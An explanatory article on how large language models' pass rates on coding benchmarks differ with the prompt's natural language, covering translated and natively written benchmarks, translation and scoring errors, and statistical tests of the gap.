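# How the performance of large language models on programming and technical tasks varies with natural language

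## What does it mean for a model to do technical work worse in one language?

A large language model is a computer program that responds to text with more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, which programmers use to write and repair software and to solve technical problems. Users can write their instructions, called prompts, in English, Hindi, Japanese or almost any other written language. A model may succeed at a task when the prompt is in one language and fail at the same task when the prompt is in another.

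### From a request to a tested program

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are often parts of words, and providers charge by the token. Software first splits the prompt into tokens. The model then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. It writes computer code the same way, because code is also text. In *Can ChatGPT Learn Chinese or Swahili?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the Dartmouth computer scientist Soroush Vosoughi says that scripts other than the Latin alphabet complicate splitting text into tokens. Japanese, for example, puts no spaces between words.

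The calculation depends on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust during training by having the model predict existing text, much of it from the web. English makes up by far the largest share of that text. Researchers call a language high-resource if much digital text exists for training and low-resource if little does. Some companies release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama 3 is open-weight, while OpenAI does not release the parameters of GPT-4o.

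Programs are convenient to study because a computer can check them. The person who sets the task also writes tests, each of which gives the program some input and compares its output with the right answer. A program usually fails the task if it gets even one test wrong. For example, *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) counts a problem as solved only if the code passes every test. A model's pass rate is the share of tasks it solves by this rule, and it is called pass@1 when the model gets a single attempt at each task.

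Repairing existing software takes a more elaborate check. The model usually works as an agent, proceeding in steps and using tools to do things like run commands and edit files. *Multi-SWE-bench* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) built repair tasks from faults that people had already reported and fixed in public projects. The team ran each project's tests three times: on the old code, on the old code with new tests added, and on the code with both the new tests and the human repair. It kept a task only if some test failed before the repair and passed after it, and the repair broke nothing. A model's repair has to make the same tests pass.

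Tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. A program that sorts "Anna, Bob, Carol" correctly may still missort Turkish names, and a test suite with only English names will not reveal the error. A high pass rate can also come from contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the test tasks or their solutions. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes earlier benchmarks that keep adding recent problems to reduce this risk.

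### Human languages and programming languages

Model performance varies with both the programming language, such as Python, Java or Rust, and the natural language of the request, such as English, Hindi or Turkish. Tokumasu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, solved 57% of a set of contest problems in Java and only 27% in JavaScript. That difference is due to the programming language, not the language of the request.

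In coding benchmarks, "multilingual" often refers to programming languages rather than natural languages. ByteDance Seed's benchmark has the word in its subtitle and covers 1,632 tasks in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. *SWE-rebench V2* still used the word this way in February 2026. Many coding benchmarks with this label keep the instructions in English throughout, as *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) points out. A reader who wants to know how well a model handles Hindi has to check whether the benchmark varied the natural language before using its score.

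To compare natural languages, researchers need a parallel benchmark, a test set that contains the same tasks in several languages. The prompt language is the language in which the model receives the task, and the language gap is the difference in pass rate between two prompt languages. A model that solves 80 of 100 tasks in English and 74 of the same tasks in Turkish has a gap of 6 percentage points, or 7.5% in relative terms. Tokumasu and colleagues instead use "language gap" to mean the difference between the highest and lowest median scores across all the languages they tested. Their figure is never negative and doesn't show whether English had the highest score.

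### Five places where a language enters the task

Suppose a shop in Izmir wants a program to sort its customers' names. One programmer asks a model in English, "Sort these customer names alphabetically." A colleague asks in Turkish, "Bu müşteri adlarını alfabetik olarak sırala." The request is the most obvious place for the language to differ, but it is seldom purely in one language, because programmers everywhere borrow English technical terms. Translating those terms can introduce errors. Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, had GPT-4 draft translations of 460 programming tasks and then corrected them by hand. One error was "Decoratore", an Italian translation of "decorator", the name of a Python feature that Italian programmers leave in English.

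The model also reads whatever surrounds the request, such as the shop's existing code, with function names like "load_customers", notes from earlier programmers and perhaps a manual. Much of this will be in English even in Izmir, since open-source projects coordinate in English and the large question-and-answer sites for programmers are mostly in English. A Turkish request may therefore come with a lot of English text, and an experimenter who translates only the request may be changing a small part of what the model reads.

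The data are the same six names whichever programmer asks: Zeynep, Çiğdem, Deniz, Şule, Işıl and İpek. The obvious Python solution, "sorted(names)", gives the wrong order because Python compares characters by their numbers in Unicode, the international standard for encoding text. Z is 90, Ç is 199 and Ş is 350, so Çiğdem and Şule come after Zeynep. English dictionary rules come closer because they treat Ç as a kind of C, but they also treat I and İ as one letter. In Turkish these are two letters, and I comes first.

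| Python's default | English dictionary rules | Turkish alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Deniz | Çiğdem | Çiğdem |
| Işıl | Deniz | Deniz |
| Zeynep | İpek | Işıl |
| Çiğdem | Işıl | İpek |
| İpek | Şule | Şule |
| Şule | Zeynep | Zeynep |

Sorting text by character number puts words in the wrong order in other languages too. In an example from Real Python, the Polish name Łukasz comes after Zbigniew. Comparing character numbers "would fail even for English", according to Unicode's FAQ page *Collation*. IBM (2015) published the correct Turkish order in a rules file for software libraries, with ç after c, ı before i and ş after s, but a programmer has to ask for it. Python's developers recommend separate locale-aware functions in their sorting guide, because alphabetical order can differ between cultures that share an alphabet. A locale is a language together with the regional conventions that software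 must respect. For Turkish in Turkey, LocalePlanet's *ICU Locale “Turkish (Turkey)” (tr_TR)* also lists a decimal comma, a full stop between thousands and the lira sign.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the language of those steps, the reasoning language, can differ from the prompt language. A model could read the Turkish request, work out in English that the list contains Turkish letters and needs Turkish rules, and reply in Turkish. Kim and colleagues mention this as one hypothesis for why translating a request may make little difference.

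Finally, the model writes natural language into the program, in the names of its parts, in comments (notes for human readers, which the computer ignores) and in messages for users. If the list is empty, the program might display "No customers found" or "Müşteri bulunamadı". Afrin and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5, all models from 2024, requests in English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. The models mostly chose English for names, but wrote comments and messages in a mixture of English and the prompt language, sometimes within one program. Such a program would pass a test that checks only the order of the customers, but the shop's staff might be unable to read its messages.

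### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says a model is worse in Turkish may mean that it understands Turkish requests less well. For example, the model might sort customers by first name when asked to sort them "soyadına göre" (by surname). An accurate English translation of the request would fix the error.

The same person may instead mean that the model knows less about software for Turkish users. It understands the request but writes "sorted(names)", which wrongly puts Çiğdem after Zeynep. It could make the same mistake for the programmer who asked in English, so translating the request would not help.

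An experimenter can separate the two by changing only the language of the request. Kim and colleagues at the translation company LILT did this. Their benchmark has 300 tasks in ten languages, nearly all written by native-speaking programmers, and each task depends on a local convention that the instructions don't state. One task is to repair a faulty Serbian sorting program, which must treat the letter pairs dž, lj and nj as single letters. Another is to find duplicate user names in a Turkish customer database, where Python's standard conversion to lower case mishandles the two kinds of i. Every task also has an English version of the instructions, with the same data and tests.

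The team compared the two versions in three of the languages, using GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, all released in 2026. English instructions changed the pass rate by at most 7 points, and by less than 5 in six of the nine combinations of model and language. Pass rates were roughly 50 to 60% either way. For these models on these tasks, then, most of the difficulty was in knowing the local rules. The result does not show how well the models understand requests in general, because the designers deliberately excluded ordinary programming problems restated in another language. It also does not cover older or smaller models.

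### Where the concern came from

Most early evaluations of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, were in English. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first broad evaluations in other languages. It covered 37 languages and seven language-processing tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding names, identifying relations between the things named, judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, common-sense reasoning and summarising. None of the tasks involved writing code. The answers date from March and early April 2023 and come from a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI has long since replaced.

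The team wrote its task instructions in English and used Google Translate to translate them into the language of each test. On questions about a passage, ChatGPT gave exactly the expected answer 56.0% of the time when everything was in English. With Turkish passages and questions, the figure was 34.5% under English instructions and 18.3% under Turkish ones. Strict scoring explains some of the gap between the two Turkish conditions, which scored 56.4 and 52.8 on a measure that gives credit for partly matching answers. On common-sense questions in French, however, ChatGPT did better with French instructions (61.7%) than with English ones (50.5%).

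ChatGPT did not always do best in English either. With English instructions, it labelled the parts of speech of 88.5% of English words correctly. It did better in seven of the sixteen other languages, including French (93.2%), Russian and Bulgarian, and worse in the other nine, including Turkish (78.6%). Communications of the ACM reported that ChatGPT recognised parts of speech as well or better in other languages than in English, but this was true of only some of them.

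When the instructions were in English, scores for identifying relations were lower in English than in twelve of the thirteen other languages. Lai and colleagues suspected that the test material caused this, because the English set was more varied and probably harder, with 5,461 examples against 1,243 in the next largest set.

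## How is the difference between languages measured?

Pass rates in Turkish and English can be compared only if the tasks are equally hard, which was doubtful in the evaluation by Lai and colleagues. A parallel benchmark avoids this problem by using the same tasks in each language. Researchers choose tasks that come with tests, translate the descriptions, check the translations, run the model on each task, preferably several times, and compare the results. An error at any of these steps can be mistaken for a difference in performance between languages.

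### Choosing and translating the tasks

Many parallel benchmarks for code start from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks that OpenAI published in 2021. Each prompt gives the first line of a function, with its name and inputs, then an English description and usually an example. One task is to list every prefix of a piece of text from shortest to longest, using a function named "all_prefixes". In the example, "abc" should give "a", "ab" and "abc". The model writes the rest of the function, and the tests call it by name.

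Researchers translate only the description, because the tests call the function by name and would fail if "all_prefixes" were given a Turkish name. The model therefore sees an English function name and an example whatever the prompt language, and it can guess some tasks from these without understanding the description. Benchmarks built this way probably understate differences in how well models understand each language.

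Peng, Chai and Li (2024) took the tasks for *HumanEval-XL* from *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022), for which Amazon's AWS AI Labs had automatically converted HumanEval's prompts and tests from Python into other programming languages. Peng and his co-authors had GPT-4 translate each description and then translate it back into English. They compared the back-translation with the original using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning that reaches 1 for identical texts, and kept the translation if the score was above 0.95. Otherwise GPT-4 tried again, up to a limit of three, and they discarded any task that still failed. They then checked a random sample by hand.

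The filter kept only 80 tasks, fewer than half of HumanEval. Each exists in 23 natural languages, including English, and 12 programming languages, for a total of 22,080 prompts, but a comparison of Greek with English in Python uses only 80 tasks. The filter may also have removed the most informative cases, since descriptions that GPT-4 cannot translate reliably are likely to be ones that models misread in other languages.

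*mHumanEval* (Raihan, Anastasopoulos and Zampieri, 2024) covers all 164 HumanEval tasks in 204 natural languages, for a total of 33,456 Python prompts, or 836,400 prompts across 25 programming languages. For each description, it collects up to 13 candidate translations from GPT-4o, Google Translate and Meta's translation model NLLB, and keeps the one with the best automatic scores. For 100 of the languages, it averages two scores: BERTScore, which compares a back-translation with the original, and CometKiwi, a model trained on human ratings that compares the translation itself with the original. It uses only BERTScore for the other 104 languages, which CometKiwi does not support.

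Raihan and colleagues set no minimum translation score. This kept all 164 tasks, but it also kept poor translations when none of the candidates was better. Translation quality was generally lower in languages with fewer digital resources. GPT-4o solved 87% of the 500 prompts with the best translation scores and 48% of the 500 with the worst. The best-scoring prompts came from the highest-resource languages and the worst from the two lowest of the six resource classes, so the drop could come from the model's weakness in the lower-resource languages, from bad translations, or from both.

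### What automatic checks miss

BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers. It pairs every word in one text with the most similar word in the other, averages the similarities in each direction, and combines the two averages. A single wrong word has little effect on such an average, even if it reverses the meaning. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found a school mathematics problem that asks in English how many girls are not in the girl scouts and in German how many are. Suppose the eight words that the two versions share match perfectly, and "not" half-matches its nearest neighbour. The score is then about 0.97, which would pass the threshold of 0.95. (Real scores would be a little lower, because the numbers for each word also depend on its neighbours.)

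Back-translation can also miss translation errors, because translating a text back can restore the original wording. Afrin and colleagues found that a GPT-4 draft translated the "key" of a Python dictionary, the label under which a program stores a value, into Spanish as "clave". They restored the English word, as they did for "decorator" in Italian. Back-translation would not reveal this error, since "clave" becomes "key" again in English. A mistranslation did more harm in a Zulu example from Raihan and colleagues, where "prime number" became a phrase that means "primary number" and GPT-4o wrote a program that finds significant digits.

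Native speakers who can program catch more of this. In the study by Afrin and colleagues, they also put quotation marks around terms that should stay in English and deleted code and context that GPT-4 had added on its own. Tokumasu and colleagues started from drafts by the translation service DeepL, which sometimes left out part of a text. Their reviewers listed the types of error they found until 50 consecutive samples produced no new ones, then used the list to correct every translation.

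Human correction has limits too. Afrin and colleagues did not have several independent translators for each language, and another Spanish speaker might have kept "clave", which Spanish programming manuals also use. Human correction is also expensive, so large benchmarks rely on machine translation. Raihan and colleagues defend this with a comparison in 15 languages, for which native speakers with a computing background wrote their own translations. The scores of the human and machine versions differed by at most 0.02 on BERTScore and 0.03 on CometKiwi, and reviewers found no serious problems with terminology. The descriptions in HumanEval are easy to translate because they use fairly general language. The comparison also favours machine translation because the team had already picked the machine versions for their high scores on these two measures.

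### Three ways to state the gap

Once the model has attempted every task in every language, researchers usually report one of three numbers:

- absolute gap = English pass rate − pass rate in the other language
- relative drop = absolute gap ÷ English pass rate
- spread = highest pass rate in any language − lowest pass rate in any language

The absolute gap is easy to read but does not show the starting point. A fall from 95% to 90% and a fall from 10% to 5% are both 5 points, although in the second case the model has lost half of its successes. The gap is also necessarily small when a model fails almost every task. CodeT5+, a small model that Peng and colleagues tested, solved fewer than 1% of the Python tasks on average in each group of languages, so its tiny gap does not show that it performs equally well across languages. The gap is small near 100% too, where a fall from 99% to 98% is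 only one point but doubles the failure rate.

The relative drop adjusts for the English pass rate but doesn't show how many more tasks the model fails. Kim and colleagues cite an average relative drop of 1.3% across ten languages on a translated version of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. That would be about a quarter of a percentage point if the English pass rate were 20%, and about one point if it were 80%.

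The spread that Tokumasu and colleagues report is never negative, so it can be similar for models with opposite patterns. On the easiest problems from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, Llama 3 did best in English and worst in Japanese, with a spread of 15.9 points. On the hardest AtCoder problems they used, OpenAI's o3-mini did best in Japanese and worst in English, with a spread of 13.2 points.

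The spread also grows with the number of languages, even if the model is equally good in all of them. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of solving any task in any language, and the benchmark has 80 tasks. Luck alone would produce an average spread of about 8 points across three languages and nearly 19 points across 23. Luck matters less in practice, because models solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never, but spreads across three and 23 languages are still not comparable.

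### Is the gap larger than chance?

A parallel benchmark allows a comparison task by task. Take an invented model that attempts 164 tasks in English and in another language:

| | Solved in the other language | Not solved in the other language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in English | 110 | 20 | 130 |
| Not solved in English | 8 | 26 | 34 |
| Total | 118 | 46 | 164 |

The English pass rate is 130 ÷ 164 = 79.3%, and the other language's pass rate is 118 ÷ 164 = 72.0%. The absolute gap is 7.3 percentage points, and the relative drop is 12 ÷ 130 = 9.2%.

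The 136 tasks with the same result in both languages do not help decide which language is better, so the comparison depends on the 28 tasks where the results differ. If the prompt language made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either language, like a coin toss. The probability that 28 fair tosses split 20 to 8 or more unevenly, in either direction, is about 0.036. This is the p-value of an exact paired test, a version of McNemar's test, and it is below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

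The p-value depends on whether the results are paired by task. If a researcher treated the two pass rates as results from two unrelated sets of 164 tasks, the p-value would be about 0.12. The paired p-value also depends on how many tasks were solved in only one language. With 40 tasks solved only in English and 28 only in the other language, the gap would still be 12 tasks, or 7.3 points, but the paired p-value would rise to about 0.18. Readers cannot run the paired test themselves if a paper reports only pass rates.

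Making more comparisons also raises the chance that some difference will look significant by luck. HumanEval-XL allows 22 comparisons with English for each model and programming language, so at the 0.05 threshold about one would look significant even if no language truly differed from English. Afrin and colleagues used McNemar's test and adjusted their p-values for the number of comparisons.

Afrin and colleagues also reported Cohen's g, which measures how lopsided the disagreements are. It is the share of disagreements that favour one language, minus one half. In the invented example it is 20 ÷ 28 − 0.5 = 0.21, which they would call a medium effect. Because g ignores tasks on which the languages agree, it can be large even when the gap in pass rates is small. For DeepSeek-V3 on Python tasks, they list a "large" effect between English and Spanish, where the pass rates were 26.9% and 24.1%.

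Running each task several times reduces the influence of chance. Tokumasu and colleagues ran each task five times and took the median score, and Afrin and colleagues ran each task ten times, generating 69,000 programs in total. Peng and colleagues and Raihan and colleagues reported pass@1 to save money or computing time. With only one attempt per task, some of the differences between languages come from the model's ordinary inconsistency, which would also cause differences between two runs of the same English prompts.

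Counting repeated runs of a task as separate tasks can make a difference between languages look more certain than it is. Afrin and colleagues compared the languages attempt by attempt, so each of the 230 Java tasks entered the test ten times. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 32.8% of these attempts with English prompts and 31.2% with Chinese ones, a statistically significant difference under this test. The gap is about 36 of 2,300 attempts, equivalent to fewer than four tasks. The researchers had set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so the ten attempts at each task were probably similar, in which case the test overstates the certainty of the difference.

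Small benchmarks make these difficulties worse. Tokumasu and colleagues used only 16 "easy" problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, so a single problem moves the score by 6.25 points. GPT-4o scored 12.5 points higher in Japanese than in English, a difference of two problems, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 18.7 points lower, a difference of three. Even if DeepSeek solved three problems only in English and none only in Japanese, the exact test would give a p-value of 0.25.

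For a difference between two languages to have a p-value below 0.05, a model must solve at least six more tasks in one language than in the other. That is a gap of 37.5 points on 16 tasks, 7.5 points on the 80 tasks of HumanEval-XL, and 3.7 points on all 164 HumanEval tasks. The gap usually has to be larger, because models usually also solve some tasks only in the language where they score lower. A single score is uncertain as well. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36.1% of 60 Python repair tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 48%.

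### Faults that look like a language gap

Adding tasks or runs does not help if the benchmark is faulty. Peter and colleagues at Google showed how much such faults can distort results on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. With the original data and a widely used scoring program, GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 80.0% in French. That would be a surprising gap for a language with so much text available.

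Part of the measured difference between languages came from the scoring. French writers may put a full stop between thousands, writing two thousand as "2.000". The scoring program treated the full stop as a decimal point and read the answer as 2. Correcting the number formats alone raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points. In Bengali, Google's Gemma 3 often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the program did not handle. Its 27-billion-parameter version scored 45.2% in Bengali before the scoring and the questions were corrected, and 91.2% afterward.

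Wrong translations accounted for most of the remaining gap. One German problem said that each additional glass was cheaper, while the English version said every second glass was. Correcting the questions as well reduced GPT-5's gap between English and French to 1.2 points, or three questions. The evidence from the translations is weaker than the evidence from the scoring, because the team retranslated questions that most of the strong models had failed and repeated the process until a model could solve them. This finds real errors, but it may also have reworded correct French sentences that the models had misread, which would make the remaining gap too small.

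*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) estimates how translation errors affect accuracy, using DeepL translations of five tests of knowledge and reasoning, none of them about programming. Language models marked the translation errors, and the study compared questions with and without them, controlling for whether the tested model had answered the English original correctly and whether the original was itself faulty. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on questions with a translation error. If a fifth of a benchmark's questions had such errors, they would add 1 to 2 points to the overall gap between languages. The error marking was rough, since even the best of the marking models, GPT-5.2, agreed only moderately with professional translators. Removing the estimated effect changed the scores more than the ranking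 of models, so a flawed translation may still be useful for comparing two models in Turkish but misleading for comparing performance in Turkish and English.

A bad translation can make a question impossible to answer correctly. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a problem whose correct answer is 40 vacant apartments, but the Chinese version says that every apartment was vacant, which makes the answer 500. Errors can also make a question easier. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) points out that when a translator handles a question and its answer options separately, the grammatical gender of a word in the question may match only one option and give away the answer.

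Several other problems affect the comparison:

- **Saturated benchmarks.** When a model solves nearly every task, the few remaining failures may come mostly from faulty questions. Average scores on MGSM were around 55% for PaLM, a Google model from 2022, and are above 90% for recent models, so the same translation errors now make up more of the gap. Afrin and colleagues preferred CoderEval, which draws its tasks from real software projects, partly because current models have outgrown HumanEval.
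- **Contamination.** HumanEval and its solutions have been on the web in English for years, but a new Zulu translation has not. A model may remember the English version and have to work out the Zulu one. AtCoder publishes its problems in Japanese and English, and LeetCode in English and Chinese. Tokumasu and colleagues found that these official languages often gave the best results, and they could not rule out that published solutions were part of the reason.
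- **Prompt templates.** Raihan and colleagues put the translated task inside an English instruction to write Python for GPT-4o, but gave Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere, only the task itself. Differences between those two models may therefore come partly from the instructions. Tokumasu and colleagues wrote the surrounding instructions in each prompt language.
- **Extracting the program.** A model's reply often mixes code with explanation, and software has to separate them. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, Tokumasu and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 57.3% of tasks in Japanese but only 28.8% in English, and that its English programs were less than half as long. A fault in the prompts or in the extraction would explain this better than a sudden weakness in English, because none of the other models showed it.
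- **Discarded results.** Afrin and colleagues measured the quality of Java programs only if they compiled, meaning that the computer could turn them into a runnable form. For Claude 3.5, 33.9% of the programs from Hindi prompts did, against 49.0% from English ones, so the comparison covers a more selected group in Hindi. Tokumasu and colleagues left GitHub Copilot out of their later results because of its low scores and because they could not control its version. They had sound reasons, but on the easiest AtCoder problems Copilot had a spread of 16.9 points while the other closed models had spreads below 2.

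The tests can also be faulty. *SwiftEval* (Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova, 2025) found critical problems in the part of HumanEval-XL that covers Swift, Apple's programming language. Each faulty task appears in all 23 natural languages, so it should not favour any of them. But if no program can pass a task's test, the task counts as a failure in every language, which makes the gap between languages look smaller.

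### Translated tasks and tasks written in the language

Even a perfect translation of HumanEval would consist of tasks written for English-speaking programmers. Kim and colleagues argue that translated benchmarks mainly measure how well a model understands the prompts, rather than how useful it is to a developer working in another language.

Even comprehension may have little effect on scores in some translated benchmarks. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) examined by hand every error that Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, made on competition mathematics problems translated into 11 languages. Most were mistakes in logic or calculation, and few came from misunderstanding the question. Better scores on this benchmark therefore mostly reflect better mathematics. A language gap is still possible, because a model could understand a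 Swahili question but reason less well about it than about the English version.

Tasks written by native speakers can cover things that translated tasks would not, such as local sorting rules, but the tasks then differ between languages. If a model solves 60% of the Turkish tasks and 50% of the Serbian ones, the Serbian tasks may be harder. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by adding English versions of the instructions, although any translation errors would then be in the English versions and would make results in the other language look better.

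## How much does the prompt language matter when a model writes a program?

Most research on the language gap uses self-contained programming tasks, such as HumanEval and the contest problems on AtCoder and LeetCode. The model gets everything it needs in one prompt and writes a function, a class or a short program, and tests check whether it works. On these tasks, models from 2022 to 2024 usually did somewhat better in English than in other languages. Larger and newer models often score about the same in several languages, and some do better in Japanese or Chinese. Gaps of 10 points or more still appear, but some disappear when researchers change the programming language or the wording of the prompt, so poor understanding of the prompt's language is unlikely to be their main cause.

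### Results for models from 2022 to 2024

Peng and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023) on the 80 tasks of HumanEval-XL, with prompts in all 23 of its languages. In Python, GPT-4 solved 82.5% of the tasks with English prompts and 78.1% on average with prompts in the other 22 languages, a difference of three or four tasks. It solved one more task in Hungarian than in English, the same number in Malay and Tagalog, and fewer in the other 19 languages. Its lowest score was 71.25%, in Greek. GPT-3.5 solved 66.25% in English and 62.9% on average in the other languages.

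The order of the languages changed from one model to the next. GPT-3.5 did best in Russian, at 72.5%, while GPT-4 did better in 18 other languages than in Russian. The order also changed with the programming language, as GPT-4's pass rates show:

| Programming language | English | Highest in another language | Lowest in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 82.5% | 83.75% (Hungarian) | 71.25% (Greek) |
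| Java | 67.5% | 72.5% (Portuguese) | 53.75% (Arabic) |
| JavaScript | 80.0% | 81.25% (Hungarian, Portuguese, Russian) | 68.75% (Arabic) |
| C# | 51.25% | 63.75% (Portuguese, Spanish, Tagalog) | 52.5% (Afrikaans) |
| Perl | 62.5% | 57.5% (Hungarian) | 46.25% (Russian) |

English was the best of the 23 prompt languages for Perl and the worst for C#. With Spanish prompts, GPT-4 scored almost 4 points lower in Python than with English prompts but 12.5 points higher in C#, although the Spanish descriptions asked for the same functions. How well GPT-4 understands Spanish cannot explain both results. With one attempt per task, chance probably accounts for much of the variation.

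GPT-3.5 solved only one of the 80 Java tasks when prompted in English, and none in most other languages. It solved two thirds of the same tasks in Python, so it probably failed in Java because of the form of its replies. Its results outside Python are therefore weak evidence of how the prompt language affects performance.

Koyanagi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Multiple Natural Languages on Code Suggestion*, tested GitHub Copilot on 756 problems from AtCoder. The team used the site's own Japanese and English versions and translated the problems into Chinese with DeepL. A native speaker who does research on software engineering checked and corrected every one. The problems come in four levels, from A (easiest) to D, with 189 at each level. Copilot offers up to ten programs for a problem, and the researchers counted the share of all the programs that passed the tests.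 Their percentages are therefore not pass rates in the usual sense, because a problem with ten suggestions counts ten times as much as a problem with one. They ran the whole experiment five times and took the median:

| Level | English | Japanese | Chinese | Relative drop from English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63.6% | 68.1% | 52.1% | 18% |
| B | 50.9% | 54.3% | 41.5% | 18% |
| C | 28.3% | 28.9% | 22.7% | 20% |
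| D | 10.4% | 11.0% | 7.8% | 25% |

The absolute gap between English and Chinese narrows from 11.5 points at level A to 2.6 at level D, but only because Copilot solves so few problems at level D. The relative drop grows slightly. At levels C and D, Japanese scores 0.6 points higher than English, which is less than the variation between runs. The English score at level C ranged from 26.6% to 31.3% across runs.

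Koyanagi and colleagues also read some of the programs that failed only in Chinese. One problem asks whether a mixture of gold and silver is pure gold, pure silver or an alloy. Copilot's program for the Chinese version handled the two pure cases but left out the alloy. The team found that Copilot tended to fail in this way when a problem had several conditions or required words as output. The expected output on AtCoder is in English or Roman letters, which Copilot may have handled poorly within Chinese text.

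The survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Wang and colleagues, who tested nine code-writing models, including StarCoder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. They found that pass@1 was at least 13% lower, in relative terms, with Chinese instructions than with English ones. In Python, the average drop was 17.2% for base models, trained only to continue text, and 14.3% for models also trained to follow instructions. The largest reported drop was in Java, where Meta's CodeLlama-34B lost 37.8%.

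*From Effectiveness to Efficiency* (2024) tested eight open-weight models and two commercial ones. On 12% of the programming tasks, the answer was correct in one of the two prompt languages and wrong in the other. This figure counts disagreements in both directions, so the overall difference in accuracy between the languages may be much smaller. The larger models still gave different results in the two languages.

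In *Evaluating Language Dependency in Large Language Models*, presented in July 2025, Pirzado, Ahmed and colleagues tested Copilot and OpenAI's Codex on 100 LeetCode problems in English and Spanish. They do not identify the versions of the systems. They translated the problems with Google's software, had a native speaker check the result, and submitted the programs to LeetCode by hand. Codex solved 92% of the problems in English and 85% in Spanish, and Copilot solved 93% and 87%. In one example, Codex's program for the English prompt passed, but its program for the Spanish prompt had a Python syntax error and could not run.

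These figures are inconsistent, so they need caution. Codex's reported accuracy on the 30 hardest problems in English is 88%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of solved problems. That score would also mean about four failures, but the same table lists nine errors. Even if the figures are right, a gap of seven problems out of 100 would be statistically significant only if Codex had solved at most one problem in Spanish that it failed in English.

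### English, Japanese and Chinese on three benchmarks

Tokumasu and colleagues extended the Copilot experiment to more models and more kinds of task. They reused the 756 AtCoder problems and added 100 problems from LeetCode and 288 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench. One BigCodeBench task requires a function that replaces values in a data table and then calculates the correlation between its columns. LeetCode does not publish all of its tests, so the team wrote 15 for each problem with ChatGPT's help and checked them on the site.

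The models were GPT-4o (the May 2024 version), o3-mini (January 2025), DeepSeek-V3.2 (late 2025, run between February and April 2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder with 14 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. Each model attempted the problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, and the scores are medians of five runs. The table below leaves out Copilot and the smallest Qwen model, which never solved more than 12.5% of the problems at any level. For AtCoder and LeetCode, the table combines the medians for the difficulty levels, weighted by the number of problems at each level.

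| Benchmark | Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder | GPT-4o | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| | o3-mini | 74% | 82% | 76% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 53% | 38% | 49% |
| LeetCode | GPT-4o | 78% | 75% | 77% |
| | o3-mini | 79% | 65% | 80% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 70% | 85% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 29% | 37% |
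| | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 70% | 64% | 70% |
| BigCodeBench | GPT-4o | 29% | 57% | 20% |
| | o3-mini | 62% | 57% | 51% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63% | 57% | 56% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 35% | 37% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 58% | 55% | 55% |

On AtCoder, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 did almost equally well in English, Japanese and Chinese, and o3-mini did best in Japanese. The two smaller models did best in English and worst in Japanese. On LeetCode, every model's English and Chinese scores were within one point of each other, while its Japanese score was 3 to 15 points lower than its English score. On BigCodeBench, every model except GPT-4o did best in English, scoring 4 to 7 points higher than in Japanese and 4 to 12 points higher than in Chinese.

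Models tended to score best when prompted in a benchmark's official languages, which are Japanese and English for AtCoder, English and Chinese for LeetCode, and English for BigCodeBench. Tokumasu and colleagues counted how often each language gave a model its best score, including ties. On LeetCode, English and Chinese each did so 11 times and Japanese twice. On AtCoder, English did so 14 times, Japanese 11 times and Chinese 7 times, although these counts include ties in which the smallest model solved nothing in any language. Published solutions in the official languages may explain the advantage, but so may weaker translations into the other languages.

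The team summarised the size of the effect with the median spread:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama and the two Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder | 2.7 points | 6.6 points |
| LeetCode | 15.6 points | 6.3 points |
| BigCodeBench | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |

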